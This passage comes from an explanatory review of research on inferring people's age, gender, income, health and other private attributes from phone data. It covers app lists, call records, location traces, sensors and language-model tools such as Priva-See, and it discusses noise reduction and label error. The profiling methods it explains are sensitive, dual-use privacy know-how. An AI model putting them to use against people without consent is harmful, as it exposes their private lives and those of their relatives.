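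Their method, called THEFT, combines two records. One lists up to 200 recently used mini-apps, with the category of each and how many times the user opened it in the past 30 days. The other divides 100 seconds of activity into half-second steps and shows which button, if any, the user pressed in each. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, makes a prediction from the two records.

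The researchers invited 38.4 million active users to take part and collected data for 50 days from the 288,895 who agreed. They kept the 219,826 people who shared every attribute and whose answers matched Alipay's records. The group resembled the Chinese population in age, gender and the other attributes. But fewer than 0.6% of those invited were included, and people willing to share so much may use the app differently from others.

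Cai and colleagues trained the model on 200 people, as many as an insider might be able to match with entries in leaked databases. They used another 200 to adjust it and tested it on the remaining 219,426. Its accuracy averaged 65.2% across seven attributes. They compare this with random guessing, which would average 44%. Always choosing the largest class would average about 55%, based on the class sizes in the paper, and is a tougher comparison.

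The researchers were more interested in finding people about whom the model could be nearly certain. A neural network tends to be overconfident, so its stated probabilities need correcting first. For two classes with raw scores a and b, the corrected probability of the first is

p = e^(a/t) / (e^(a/t) + e^(b/t))

where t is a number called the temperature. With scores of 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives 95%, while a temperature of 2 gives 82%. The researchers used the second group of 200 people to choose the temperature, so that confidence would match actual accuracy. They then accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 90% and marked the rest "unknown". In the first case the model would return an answer, and in the second it would not.

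| Attribute | Largest class | Samples with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.3% | 11.0% | 97.7% |
| Size and wealth of city (three classes) | 43.4% | 12.0% | 97.3% |
| Age (four classes) | 38.0% | 23.9% | 98.6% |
| Property ownership | 51.4% | 4.9% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle ownership | 79.0% | 14.7% | 91.9% |
| Marital status | 69.7% | 19.9% | 93.5% |
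| Parenthood | 53.6% | 25.8% | 91.3% |
| *Average* | *55.1%* | *16.1%* | *95.5%* |

Average accuracy fell to 88.7% when the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80%, and to 82.8% at 70%. The vehicle result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing "no vehicle" for everyone would have been right for 79% of the participants. For age and city, the model was far more accurate than guessing the most common category for everyone.

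Cai and colleagues describe the 16.1% in their summary as a share of users, but in their results it is a share of samples, and each user supplied five. An insider who could wait for a revealing sample might therefore reach more than 16.1% of users. On a service with a billion users, even 1% would be ten million people.

The mini-app list alone predicted users' attributes with an average accuracy of 61.1%. The button presses reached 54.4%, no better than always choosing the largest class. To explain the results, the researchers examined the users whose attributes the model predicted confidently. Among them, property owners paid electricity bills, while people without property looked at rental listings. Vehicle owners opened mini-apps for petrol stations. Users over 65 pressed fewer buttons but used "back" more often, perhaps because they had more trouble finding the right page. These differences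 are probably smaller among users as a whole, because the model was confident about people whose behaviour was distinctive.

The researchers reported the problem to all 31 companies and to a standards association. Four companies promised to mention mini-app histories in their privacy policies, and the association said it would set standards for collecting and using the histories. Developers also discussed storing them for less time and protecting them like other sensitive data.

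Classing the history as sensitive could keep an employee from getting the data needed to run the model, which a new paragraph in a privacy policy would not do. Shortening the records would help a little. When Cai and colleagues halved the length of both, overall accuracy fell by about five points. They also considered randomly altering the data, but thought this would spoil features that depend on the history, such as showing users their favourite mini-apps. They judged secure hardware too expensive for hundreds of millions of users and left open the question of a better defence.

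### Current limits on reading the app list

Many apps once used their free access to the list. According to *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021), Pham and colleagues examined 2,917 Android apps and found that over half contained code to retrieve it. The app's own code retrieved the list in only a quarter of those. In the rest, the code came from third-party libraries, which developers add for purposes such as advertising. A developer might not have known that the app was collecting the list.

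Apps built for Android 11 or later can no longer see every installed app by default. According to Google, they can still detect some system software, the app store that installed them, and apps that interact with them in certain ways. They can also detect other apps that their developers have declared in advance. Apps built for older versions of Android can still see every installed app.

Google lets apps in its own store see the full list of installed apps only if their main purpose requires it. Google's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* lists antivirus software, file managers, browsers and device search as examples. Banking apps and digital wallets may get a temporary exception for security purposes, but lenders may not use the list in connection with personal loans. Google also forbids developers to sell the list or share it for advertising or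 analytics. It enforces these rules by reviewing apps and removing offenders from the store, so they don't protect against apps installed from elsewhere.

An iPhone app cannot request a list of installed apps. It can ask iOS whether the phone has an app that opens a particular kind of link, but the developer must declare the kinds of link in advance. Apple's *canOpenURL(_:)* sets a maximum of 50 for apps built for iOS 15 or later, reduced to 25 for those built for iOS 27, the 2026 version. A developer who complained about the first limit in 2021 reported in a forum thread that Apple had replied that the limit was meant to make it harder for apps to find out what else people had installed. Apple now discourages developers from using the check, though it still works. Crosley points out in *canOpenURL Is Deprecated* (2026) that Apple has given only technical reasons for the latest change.

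Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also forbid developers from collecting information about installed apps for analytics, advertising or marketing, a rule that MacRumors reported in June 2018.

Knowing whether each of 25 apps is installed reveals much less than a full list, but it still reveals something about the user. Malmi and Weber's model predicted gender correctly 73.6% of the time using only 125 common apps, though nobody seems to have published a figure for 25. The limits apply only to apps that try to detect other apps. Apple and Google still know which apps people download from their stores, and a super-app's owner knows which mini-apps people open.

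## Calls, traffic, location and combined phone records

Phones also keep records of calls, messages, places and nearby devices, and anyone who holds several of these records can combine them. In 2012 the phone maker Nokia ran the Mobile Data Challenge, a competition that tested how much the combined records reveal. The competitors designed their features by hand. A few years later, researchers trained neural networks on call records with little preparation. Some recent systems give a written description of a person's data to a language model and need no labelled users.

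### The Nokia challenge

*The Mobile Data Challenge* (Laurila, Gatica-Perez and colleagues, 2012) describes the data that Nokia and two Swiss research institutions collected from 185 volunteers around Lake Geneva between October 2009 and March 2011. The volunteers carried phones that logged their calls, texts, app use, calendar entries, motion and location, as well as nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. The phones did not store the content of messages or photos. They logged about 240,000 calls, 8 million app events and 26 million location points. Many of the volunteers knew each other, and about two-thirds were aged 22 to 33.

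In one part of the competition, teams predicted five attributes: gender, age group, marital status, type of job and number of people in the household. They received logs and labels for 80 volunteers, then logs without labels for 34 others. The organisers measured accuracy for gender, marital status and job, and root mean square error for age and household size. A team's final score was its average improvement over a simple baseline.

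To protect the volunteers, the organisers replaced map coordinates with a numbered sequence of visited places. They also scrambled phone numbers differently for each user, so that teams could not tell which volunteers had called each other. The organisers were concerned that these links would give away the answers.

Zhong and colleagues (2013), in *User demographics prediction based on mobile data*, describe the winning entry. Each of their features was the probability of an activity in a given context, estimated from counts:

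P(activity | context) = (times the activity occurred in that context) / (all activities recorded in that context)

If a phone logged 200 activities in the evenings and 30 of them were games, the feature "game in the evening" would be 30 / 200 = 0.15. There are many such pairs of activities and contexts. According to Akter and Holder, in *Using Graphical Features To Improve Demographic Prediction From Smart Phone Data*, the team started with tens of thousands of features but had labels for only 80 people, so it discarded most of the features and averaged the predictions of several models.

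The team also adjusted its predictions using relationships between the attributes. A PhD student, for example, is unlikely to be under 16 or over 35, so a fairly confident prediction of someone's job can be used to correct the prediction of their age. These adjustments improved accuracy by about 4%.

Zhong and colleagues report accuracies of 96% for gender, 86% for marital status and 83% for job. The root mean square error was 0.69 for age and 0.66 for household size. Volunteers gave an age group instead of an exact age, so the age error is presumably measured in age groups, not years.

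These figures come from the labelled volunteers, not from the 34 whose labels the organisers kept hidden. The team trained on all but one of the labelled volunteers, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each of them. The team also used these results to choose its models, so the best score is too optimistic. In a group of 80, three fewer mistakes raise accuracy by almost four points. Akter and Holder note that an earlier workshop report from the same group gave only 89% for gender and 78% for job.

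Results varied widely between teams and attributes. Mohrehkesh, Ji and colleagues (2012), in *Demographic prediction of mobile user from phone usage*, reported accuracies from 45% to 87% depending on the attribute. Akter and Holder compared four teams, whose accuracy ranged from 83% to 89% for gender and from 40% to 83% for job. In the data Akter and Holder used, 54% of volunteers worked full-time, so the two weakest job models, at 40% and 50%, may have been less accurate than always guessing "full-time".

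In *Inferring user profile attributes from multidimensional mobile phone sensory data*, Yu, Xu and colleagues later inferred age, gender and personality by combining basic information about the phone with data from unlocking the screen and playing games.

### A week of calls as a grid

Nokia needed volunteers, but a telephone operator already has call records for all its customers. *Modeling the Temporal Nature of Human Behavior for Demographics Prediction* (Felbo, Sundsøy and colleagues, 2015) used 14 weeks of records from an operator in Western Europe, covering about 150,000 people and more than 250 million calls and texts. Each record included the cell tower the phone was using. The researchers had humanitarian uses in mind, because phone records can help plan disaster relief in countries with poor statistics but often lack the users' age and gender.

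The best existing method used 1,440 hand-made features, such as how often someone replies within a conversation and how evenly their calls are spread among their contacts. Felbo and colleagues wanted a neural network to find useful patterns by itself. They turned each week of a person's records into eight grids, each with seven rows for the days and 24 columns for the hours. The grids recorded the number of calls, the number of texts, the number of different contacts and the total call time, separately for incoming and outgoing communication.

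If someone calls two friends between 2 and 3 p.m. on Tuesday and talks for ten minutes in total, the cell for that hour would hold 2 in the grid for outgoing calls, 2 in the grid for outgoing contacts and 10 in the grid for outgoing call time (if the unit is minutes). Each row starts at 4 a.m., so that a late Saturday night falls in a single row.

The researchers used a convolutional network, the type that the winners of the gait challenge had applied to images of walking data. It slides small filters along each row. A filter that covers four hours computes this value at hour k:

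o_k = σ(b + w₀i_k + w₁i_(k+1) + w₂i_(k+2) + w₃i_(k+3))

Here i is the number in each cell, and the network learns the weights w and the constant b during training. The function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero.

A simple made-up filter might have weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1 and a constant of zero. If someone makes 0, 1, 3 and 4 calls in four successive hours, the sum is −0 − 1 + 3 + 4 = 6. If the calls fall from 4 to 3, 1 and 0, the sum is −6, which σ turns into nearly zero. The filter therefore detects a rise in calling. Because the network applies the same filter to every hour and every day, it can recognise a pattern on Friday that it learned from Tuesdays. The real filters cover all eight grids at once, and their weights are learned in training.

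Five layers of filters run along the rows, each using the output of the one before. The first four find patterns lasting a few hours, and the fifth covers the whole day. A sixth layer runs down the columns and combines the seven days. The last layers turn the result into a probability for each class.

Felbo and colleagues looked at the two weeks that the network classified with the highest confidence, one as a man's and one as a woman's. In the first, the user contacted many people between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on workdays, while in the second, outgoing contacts were spread across the day. The network may partly be detecting who has a job with fixed hours. If so, it could be less accurate in a country where more or fewer women have such jobs.

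The network handles one week at a time, so the researchers tried three ways of combining a person's weeks. The first averages the weekly probabilities, so that 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.7. The second adds an LSTM, a network with a memory, which takes the weeks in order. The third uses the 400 numbers that the original network computes for each week just before its final prediction. These numbers are an embedding, a trained model's representation of an input, which other models can reuse. The researchers calculated the average and spread of each number over all the person's weeks, did the same for the weekly probabilities, and gave all the results to a second classifier, a support vector machine.

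| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for age (three groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the largest class | 56.3% | 35.7% |
| Hand-made features | 78.2% | 61.6% |
| Network, averaging the weeks | 78.3% | 60.7% |
| Network with memory | 78.4% | 61.3% |
| Network and second classifier | 79.7% | 63.1% |

The researchers tested the methods on 40,000 people whose data they had not used for training, so these results are much more reliable than those from the Nokia challenge. Learned features raised accuracy by only 1.5 points for both attributes. However, the network did not use information about where people were when they called, which the hand-made features included, and the researchers did not have to invent 1,440 features for it. The order of the weeks seems to matter little, since the method that ignored it did best.

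To test how much the timing of calls contributes, Felbo and colleagues randomly shuffled the values in each grid, which kept the amount of activity the same but destroyed the daily and weekly pattern. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% for gender and from 60.7% to 54.0% for age. Without timing, the network was still 14 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender, compared with 22 points with timing. How much people call and text apparently reveals more about their gender than when they do it.

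Using the phone rarely gave people little protection. Among users with fewer calls and texts than the median, accuracy for gender was still 76.9%.

### Inference from a person's contacts

Felbo and colleagues counted each person's contacts but did not use the contacts' own age or gender. Other researchers do. People often call others of a similar age, so an operator that knows the ages of some customers can estimate the ages of the people they talk to. Nokia's organisers prevented this kind of inference by scrambling the phone numbers.

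A simple version of this method estimates each user's unknown age from the ages of their contacts, weighted by the number of calls. Suppose someone made six calls to people in their twenties, two to people in their fifties and two to a person of unknown age. Six of the eight calls to people of known age went to people in their twenties, so the first estimate is a 75% probability that the caller is also in their twenties. The method estimates the unknown contact's age in the same way, from that person's own contacts. It then repeats the calculation with the new estimates until they stop changing much.

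*Inference of demographic attributes based on mobile phone usage patterns* tested a method of this type, called diffusion, on mobile phone users in Mexico. Diffusion did significantly better than standard models that used only each person's own calling patterns. Dong, Chawla and colleagues (2017) used the network of contacts to predict gender with over 80% accuracy from calls, and age with 73% accuracy from texts. Their gender result is about the same as that of Felbo and colleagues, but the two groups used different data, so the similarity is weak evidence about which method is better.

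Felbo and colleagues object that contact-based methods need the age or gender of a large part of the population in advance. In many developing countries, most customers buy prepaid SIM cards, and the operator may not know who they are. Researchers would have to collect labels through surveys, which reach too few people for the labels to spread through the network. The objection is weaker where many customers have contracts, since they usually give their age and gender when they sign up. The operator can then estimate a prepaid customer's age from the ages her friends and relatives gave.

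### Network traffic and places

The owner of a Wi-Fi network can often tell from server addresses which apps and websites someone is using, so traffic can serve as a rough log of app use. Researchers who analysed the network traffic of 143 users predicted gender with 83.9% accuracy. This is close to the 82.3% that Malmi and Weber achieved with a full list of apps, but with so few users, chance could easily move the 83.9% figure by six points either way.

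Location can also be informative on its own. Akter and Holder used only the GPS data from the Nokia volunteers. They first tried the exact addresses people visited, but these helped little because they differed so much from one person to the next. They then looked up each position in OpenStreetMap, a free, volunteer-made map, and replaced it with one of 171 categories, such as school, restaurant or post office.

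For each volunteer, the researchers drew a graph with a point for every category visited and a line between two categories if the person had moved from one to the other. The graphs contained 7,430 different lines across all volunteers. The researchers treated each point or line as a yes-or-no feature and selected the most informative features for each attribute.

| Features | Gender | Age group | Job |
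|---|---|---|---|
| None (always choosing the largest class) | 61.8% | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| Categories visited | 68.8% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Moves between categories | 86.0% | 66.5% | 72.4% |
| Both | 86.0% | 63.3% | 76.9% |

Moves between places could plausibly reveal more than the places themselves. Going from a school to an office suggests a different life from going from a school to a supermarket. But the jump for gender, from 69% to 86%, is suspiciously large. Akter and Holder seem to have selected the features using everyone's labels before dividing the volunteers into training and test groups. Judging from the percentages, there were about 157 people. There were so many lines to choose from that up to about 370 would pass a conventional 5% significance test even if none were related to gender. Selecting lines that happen to fit the people in the test group makes the model look better than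 it is. The model that used only the 171 categories had fewer features to select from, so its more modest results are probably closer to the truth.

### Language models and unlabelled data

All these methods need training data from people whose attributes are already known. A language model may not need such data, because it has learned from ordinary text how people of different ages and incomes tend to live. If a description of someone's week includes two trips to a primary school every weekday, the model can guess that the person is a parent. Performing a task without training on labelled examples of it is called zero-shot inference.

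Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *HiCoTraj*, applied the idea to location traces, with funding from a research agency of the US intelligence services. Their software first turns a trace into a written diary of the week, which gives the name and type of each place and the time spent there. It adds summaries, such as the average number of activities on weekdays and at weekends. A language model then works through three stages:

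1. It lists facts from the diary, such as the types of places visited and the hours of activity, without interpreting them.
2. It describes habits that these facts suggest, including work routine, spending and social life.
3. It predicts the attribute and gives its reasons, a confidence score and alternative answers.

To estimate income in the third stage, the model rates five clues from 1 to 10. These include how expensive the places are, which kinds of shops the person uses and how they travel to work. The model then chooses one of six income brackets.

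Xie and colleagues tested two small, openly available models on 6,000 traces:

| Attribute | Number of classes | Random guessing | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 25.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Income | 6 | 16.7% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Education | 5 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 23.8% |

The models did better than random guessing, but not by much for education. Always choosing the largest class would be a harder baseline to beat, but Xie and colleagues do not report its accuracy. They report that the models were less reliable on the smaller classes. Using all three stages may not help much. Leaving out the first or second stage lowered accuracy for income by less than half a percentage point, which could be chance.

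A more serious limitation is that the traces come from NUMOSIM, a synthetic dataset of simulated people, although the paper's summary calls them real-world data. The results therefore show that a language model can recover some of the links between movement and demographics in a simulation. Real people may be easier or harder to classify.

For *SensorPersona*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,580 hours of data from 20 real people, who ran an app on their own phones for up to three months. The app recorded sound, motion, location, network information, battery level, screen brightness and steps. The system is meant to give a personal AI assistant a description of its user, so it writes short statements in ordinary language instead of choosing from fixed classes. It might describe someone as a frequent cross-border traveller or as sensitive to prices.

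Language models interpret raw sensor readings poorly, so SensorPersona first translates them into text. A small neural network labels motion as "still" or "moving", and Google Maps supplies the names of places within 100 metres. Other software transcribes speech and uses the sound of the user's voice to separate the user's speech from other people's. The system merges similar successive moments, which removes much of the repetition. A language model then summarises each stretch of time as a series of episodes and looks for traits that several episodes support.

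Traits can go out of date, so each one has a weight:

w = n × e^(−d/30)

where n is the number of episodes that support the trait and d is the number of days since the last one. A trait with six episodes has a weight of 6 on the day of the latest episode and about 2.2 after 30 days. If someone spends the winter break in their home town, the habits they showed there gradually lose weight once they return to work.

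To test SensorPersona, Yang and colleagues asked the participants to describe themselves in a questionnaire. A language model then judged recall, the share of these self-descriptions that matched a trait the system had inferred. Two existing systems for interpreting sensor data found about a quarter of the self-reported traits. SensorPersona's recall was up to 31.4% higher than that of the systems the researchers compared it with. Recall was also up to 17.3% higher with Claude Opus 4.6 than with open models such as Qwen3-8B, one of the two models that Xie and colleagues had used. Larger models might therefore improve on the HiCoTraj results too.

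Participants gave the inferred traits an average rating of 4.35 out of 5, and some reported that the system had identified things about them that they had not recognised themselves. The study gives no accuracy figures for age, gender or income, so its results cannot be compared with those of the classifiers. The system also relies heavily on the microphone. People mention their work, families and plans in conversation, so a system that transcribes speech can often get these facts directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

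Yang and colleagues estimate that the language model in such a system costs less than a dollar a day per user. The app used an extra 0.3% of the battery per hour.

### Priva-See

Contacts, calendars and photos can reveal even more than sensor readings, because they contain names, appointments and pictures. Radway and colleagues built a phone app called Priva-See to test what an advertising company could learn from this data with language models. The app asks for the same permissions as many social media apps. Once the user agrees, it uploads up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders (reminders only from iPhones), up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. It favours photos that are likely to be revealing, such as screenshots.

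Two openly available language models, one of which can analyse images, draw inferences from each type of data separately. The system then selects the five inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. The process took less than three minutes on average. The models had no training on labelled users for this purpose, so this is also zero-shot inference.

The researchers recruited 465 adults in the United States through a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received five inferences, which makes 2,325 in total. The researchers sorted them by subject, and one inference could belong to several categories:

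| Category | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Location | 24.7% |
| Activities | 17.6% |
| Financial status | 17.4% |
| Relationships | 11.3% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Interests | 9.3% |
| Demographics | 9.1% |
| Medical conditions | 8.5% |
| Education | 7.8% |
| Religion | 4.5% |
| Mental health | 2.6% |
| Politics | 2.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 1.4% |

Priva-See identifies whatever stands out in a person's data, whereas most earlier studies chose a few attributes in advance and predicted them for everyone. It can therefore reveal sensitive attributes that no one thought to build a classifier for. For one participant, it inferred attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the name of the medicine, partly from a calendar entry celebrating two months of taking it. For another, it inferred money problems from reminders about instalment payments.

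Some of these examples require little inference because the calendar entry almost contains the answer. Others rest on much weaker evidence. For example, Priva-See inferred that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area did. The participant rated this as accurate, but the same reasoning would be wrong about every neighbour who is not a member.

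Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 30.9% as inaccurate (17.8% extremely and 13.1% somewhat) and were neutral on the remaining 3.6%. Accuracy was highest when telephone area codes (62.3%) or calendar entries and reminders (59.3%) appeared in the models' explanations for their inferences.

Mistaken assumptions about income accounted for a third of the errors. The models often inferred that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy, and this mistake was probably more common because the participants had lower incomes than Americans in general. In other cases, the information was out of date or was about somebody else. Priva-See inferred that one participant had a personal connection to a horse, possibly as its owner or rider, but the person in the photos was the participant's daughter.

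Asking people to rate inferences about themselves lets researchers check facts they could hardly verify in any other way, such as whether a participant takes a certain medicine or has applied for benefits. Participants know these facts, so a rating of "accurate" for a specific statement of this kind is good evidence that the inference is correct.

The ratings are less informative when a statement is vague. Priva-See described one participant as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income who probably had dependents, a description that would fit millions of Americans. Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept general descriptions as true of themselves in particular. Participants might also deny a correct inference because it is embarrassing. SensorPersona's high ratings have the same weaknesses.

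The ratings also do not show what Priva-See missed, such as how many participants had an illness that it failed to detect. The system also selected its five inferences partly for their likely accuracy. A company that wanted to know every user's religion or income would also have to guess about people whose data contained few clues, and those guesses would presumably be wrong more often. The 48.8% therefore cannot be compared with an accuracy of 80% for gender, where guessing alone would be right about half the time, or with the accuracy of data brokers on age and gender.

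Radway and colleagues expect a large company to do better than Priva-See because it would have more data and computing power. They limited the number of photos and the processing time to keep participants' waits short. Even with these limits, seeing the inferences made participants less comfortable about sharing such data with apps.

Many of the inferences extended beyond the participant. In 23.9% of cases the subject was "you or someone close to you", a wording that makes a statement easier to rate as accurate. Another 9.6% concerned a family member or relationship, and 2.2% concerned a child (these categories overlap). From a calendar entry about an ultrasound scan, Priva-See inferred that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. The app had asked only the phone's owner for permission, so the sister-in-law could not refuse.

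## What noise reduction does for the prediction

Noise is variation in data or labels that carries no information about the attribute being predicted. Data about somebody else are one form of it. Priva-See, for example, linked one participant with a horse because the participant's daughter appeared with it in the photos. Noise gets into phone data when sensors measure inaccurately, when phones record behaviour unrelated to the attribute (such as an hour left on a desk or a game that a friend's child plays), when records have gaps, and when labels are wrong.

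Researchers reduce noise by filtering the readings, rejecting windows, removing unusual records, dropping features or averaging several predictions. All of these except averaging discard part of the data, so they help only if that part was noise.

### Sensor error and filtering

Ahmed, Ali and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting physiological developments from human gait using smartphone sensor data*, treat each accelerometer reading as a sum of three parts:

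reading = gravity + movement of the leg + random error

Random error is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so averaging reduces it. If a single reading is typically off by 0.02 units of gravity, the average of four readings is typically off by 0.01, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. A moving average, the simplest filter, replaces each reading with the average of its neighbours.

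Averaging does not reduce bias, an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. *Data-Driven Denoising of Stationary Accelerometer Signals* (2022) compared a consumer smartphone with a high-end sensor while both lay still. More of the phone's error came from bias than from random fluctuation, possibly because knocks had pushed its axes slightly out of line. The researchers used readings from the better sensor, which an ordinary app does not have, to train models that converted the phone's readings to match. The conversion made the estimated angle of the phone about ten times more accurate.

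Filtering can also delete useful information. At 100 readings a second, a moving average over ten readings preserves about 92% of the height of a 2.2-hertz oscillation, the rhythm of ordinary walking, so it would suit a step counter. But it removes a 10-hertz oscillation completely, because every average covers one full cycle. Ruhan and colleagues found a difference between male and female participants in the range from 9 to 12 hertz, where this filter preserves at most 16% of an oscillation's height.

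Random sensor error does not seem to limit the accuracy of A-GE, a system that checks age from the way someone holds a phone, by much. Gharib and colleagues found that going from 60 to 500 readings a second, which gave the model about eight times as many readings to average over, raised accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, or two people in a test of 146.

### Rejecting windows and removing outliers

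Even a perfect sensor would record a lot of irrelevant movement. Ahmed and colleagues had 63 people walk about 15 metres with the same phone in the right pocket, then cut off the beginning and end of each recording, when the person was putting the phone in or taking it out. This works in an experiment because the researchers know when the walk began. An app on someone's own phone has to identify which stretches of the recording to use.

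A-GE makes a prediction from a window of readings only if enough readings arrived at the expected times, someone is holding the phone, and no hard tap or sudden movement masks the rest of the signal. Gharib and colleagues chose to discard poor windows rather than filter them because a filter might remove the part of the signal that carries information about age. That concern is plausible, since a simple moving average leaves little of the signal above 9 hertz, but they report no test of A-GE with filtering.

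The reported accuracy covers only windows that passed the checks, and Gharib and colleagues do not report what share was rejected. People whose hands shake badly might fail the checks repeatedly and never get a prediction, and the accuracy figure would not reflect this.

A borrowed phone would pass all three checks, since someone is holding it. Researchers can look for this kind of noise by finding records that don't fit the rest, but an unusual record isn't necessarily wrong. In *Predicting customer's gender and age depending on mobile phone data*, Al-Zuabi, Jafar and Aljoumaa (2019) grouped customers of the Syrian operator SyriaTel by their calling patterns and looked for abnormal ones. Some customers averaged more than 60 calls or more than two hours of calls a day. The researchers later learned that these customers' jobs explained the heavy use. Deleting their records might have made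 little difference to predicting gender, but it would have removed some of the best evidence for predicting occupation.

Researchers can also drop features instead of records. Al-Zuabi and colleagues computed 220 features per customer and condensed them into 10 or 100 mixtures, which made their models faster but did not improve the predictions. Malmi and Weber lost almost nine points of accuracy when they dropped the less popular apps, so features that look like noise can help the prediction.

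### Sarker's method for removing unusual calls

*A Machine Learning based Robust Prediction Model for Real-life Mobile Phone Data* (Sarker, 2019) presents an automatic way to find records of uncharacteristic behavior. The model predicts how someone will handle a phone call, so it offers only indirect evidence about predicting age, gender and other demographic attributes. Sarker used call logs from ten people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covering between two and nine months each. Each record gives the circumstances of a call, such as the time, the place and the other person, and whether the user accepted, rejected, missed or made it.

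The method relies on naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the probabilities of the separate circumstances as if they were independent. It processes each user's training data separately:

1. Count how often each circumstance occurs with each outcome, and turn the counts into probabilities.
2. For each call, multiply these to get the probability of its circumstances given each outcome. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so in that case add one to each count first, a correction called the Laplace estimator.
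3. Multiply by how common each outcome is, and predict the outcome with the highest result.
4. Among the calls predicted correctly, find the lowest probability of the circumstances given the actual outcome. This is the user's noise threshold.
5. Remove every wrongly predicted call whose probability is below the threshold.
6. Train a decision tree on the remaining calls.

Sarker illustrates the probabilities with nine example calls, five rejected and four accepted. In one of them, the user is in a meeting at the office on a Friday and accepts a call from the boss. One of the four accepted calls came from the boss, and the example has five kinds of caller, so the corrected probability of "boss" given "accept" is (1 + 1) / (4 + 5) = 2/9. Treating the time, the place and the situation the same way gives:

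P(circumstances | accept) = 2/8 × 3/6 × 2/7 × 2/9 ≈ 0.0079

P(circumstances | reject) = 4/9 × 6/7 × 4/8 × 1/10 ≈ 0.0190

Multiplying by 4/9 and 5/9, the shares of accepted and rejected calls, gives 0.0035 for "accept" and 0.0106 for "reject". The classifier therefore predicts that the user rejected the call, which is wrong. The lowest probability among the correctly predicted calls is 0.0119. Since 0.0079 is below this threshold, the method removes the boss's call as noise. It also removes a call from the user's mother that the user accepted during a seminar. (The result is the same if the correction applies only where a product would otherwise be zero.)

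These calls are hardly mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarker says a person would accept a call from an elderly mother in a meeting, and one of his example rules is that the user accepts calls from the boss in meetings. A decision tree can't learn that rule if noise reduction removes the only call supporting it. This is less likely in a real log with thousands of calls, where accepting calls from a boss who rings often would no longer look improbable, but noise reduction could still remove rare and meaningful exceptions.

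In the real logs, the method flagged between 0.24% and 5.35% of the training calls, depending on the user. Sarker did not remove any test calls, which matters because removing difficult cases from a test raises the score without improving the model. He reports that prediction improved on average across the ten users, but shows the gain only in a chart.

A researcher who used this method to predict gender would remove people instead of calls. Men whose apps resemble those of most women would be among the first removed. The model might then become more accurate for typical users and less accurate for everyone else.

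### Missing records

Kiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping*, measured how much data phones failed to record in six health studies. Together the studies had 211 participants, many of them Harvard students, and about 29,500 days of observation. The researchers excluded planned gaps, such as those left when a study saves battery by recording location for one minute in every ten. The remaining gaps can occur because someone forgets to charge the phone or turns location off, or because the operating system restricts the app.

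At the start of the studies, about 19% of the expected accelerometer data and 27% of the expected location data were missing. These rates rose by about 0.5% and 0.9% a week, respectively, in relative terms, so after half a year about 34% of the location data would have been missing. The participants had agreed to take part and had installed an app designed for the purpose.

Gaps in the data distort any feature based on a total. If a phone records only half of someone's day, the person seems to visit fewer places. Dividing the total by the hours recorded corrects this if the gaps fall at random, but not if the battery always runs out in the evening, when the person socialises. Kiang and colleagues write that discarding periods with too many gaps is common but largely ignores the problem. Filling the gaps with estimates requires assumptions about why the data are missing, and they found few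 well-founded methods for phone data.

The gaps did not differ reliably by age, gender or education, but Black participants had a rate of missing accelerometer data about 64% higher than that of White participants. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6% to 152%, and only 31 participants were Black. If the difference is real, a researcher who discards people with many gaps will remove a larger share of Black participants than of White participants from the training data. A model whose input includes the gaps might also use them as a weak clue to race.

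### Wrong labels

A telephone operator takes its age and gender labels from the details customers give when they sign a contract, but the person who signs isn't always the person who uses the phone. If a father holds the contract for his daughter's line, for example, the operator records her calls as those of a middle-aged man.

*Quantifying gender preferences across humans lifespan* (2016), a study of calls between customers of a European operator, removed everyone with several subscriptions under one contract to reduce noise. That still left more than 2.4 million people, though it probably removed many families.

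Al-Zuabi and colleagues instead spent about six months collecting the real users' age and gender for some 18,000 SyriaTel lines. They excluded the age and gender in the contract from the model's features because they considered them unreliable. Their best model predicted gender with 85.6% accuracy and age in three groups with 65.5%. Comparing the gender result with that of Felbo and colleagues, who had lower accuracy despite having data on far more customers, reveals little about the value of clean labels. Men made up 64% of the Syrian sample, while the larger class made up 56% of Felbo and colleagues' data, so the two models beat always guessing the larger class by similar margins of 22 and 23 points.

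Wrong labels in the test data make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model predicts gender correctly for 850 of 1,000 people, and 10% of the labels are wrong, regardless of whether the model is right:

| | People | Label correct | Label wrong | Scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 850 | 765 | 85 | 765 |
| Model wrong | 150 | 135 | 15 | 15 |
| *Total* | *1,000* | *900* | *100* | *780* |

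The model scores 78% although its true accuracy is 85%. It loses 85 correct predictions because the label is wrong and gains 15 where its own mistake happens to match the label's. In general, with two classes, a true accuracy of a and a share e of wrong labels, the expected score is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A perfect model would score only 90% here. Someone who knows the share of wrong labels can reverse the calculation:

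a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.85

*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* extends this kind of correction to other measures of a model's performance.

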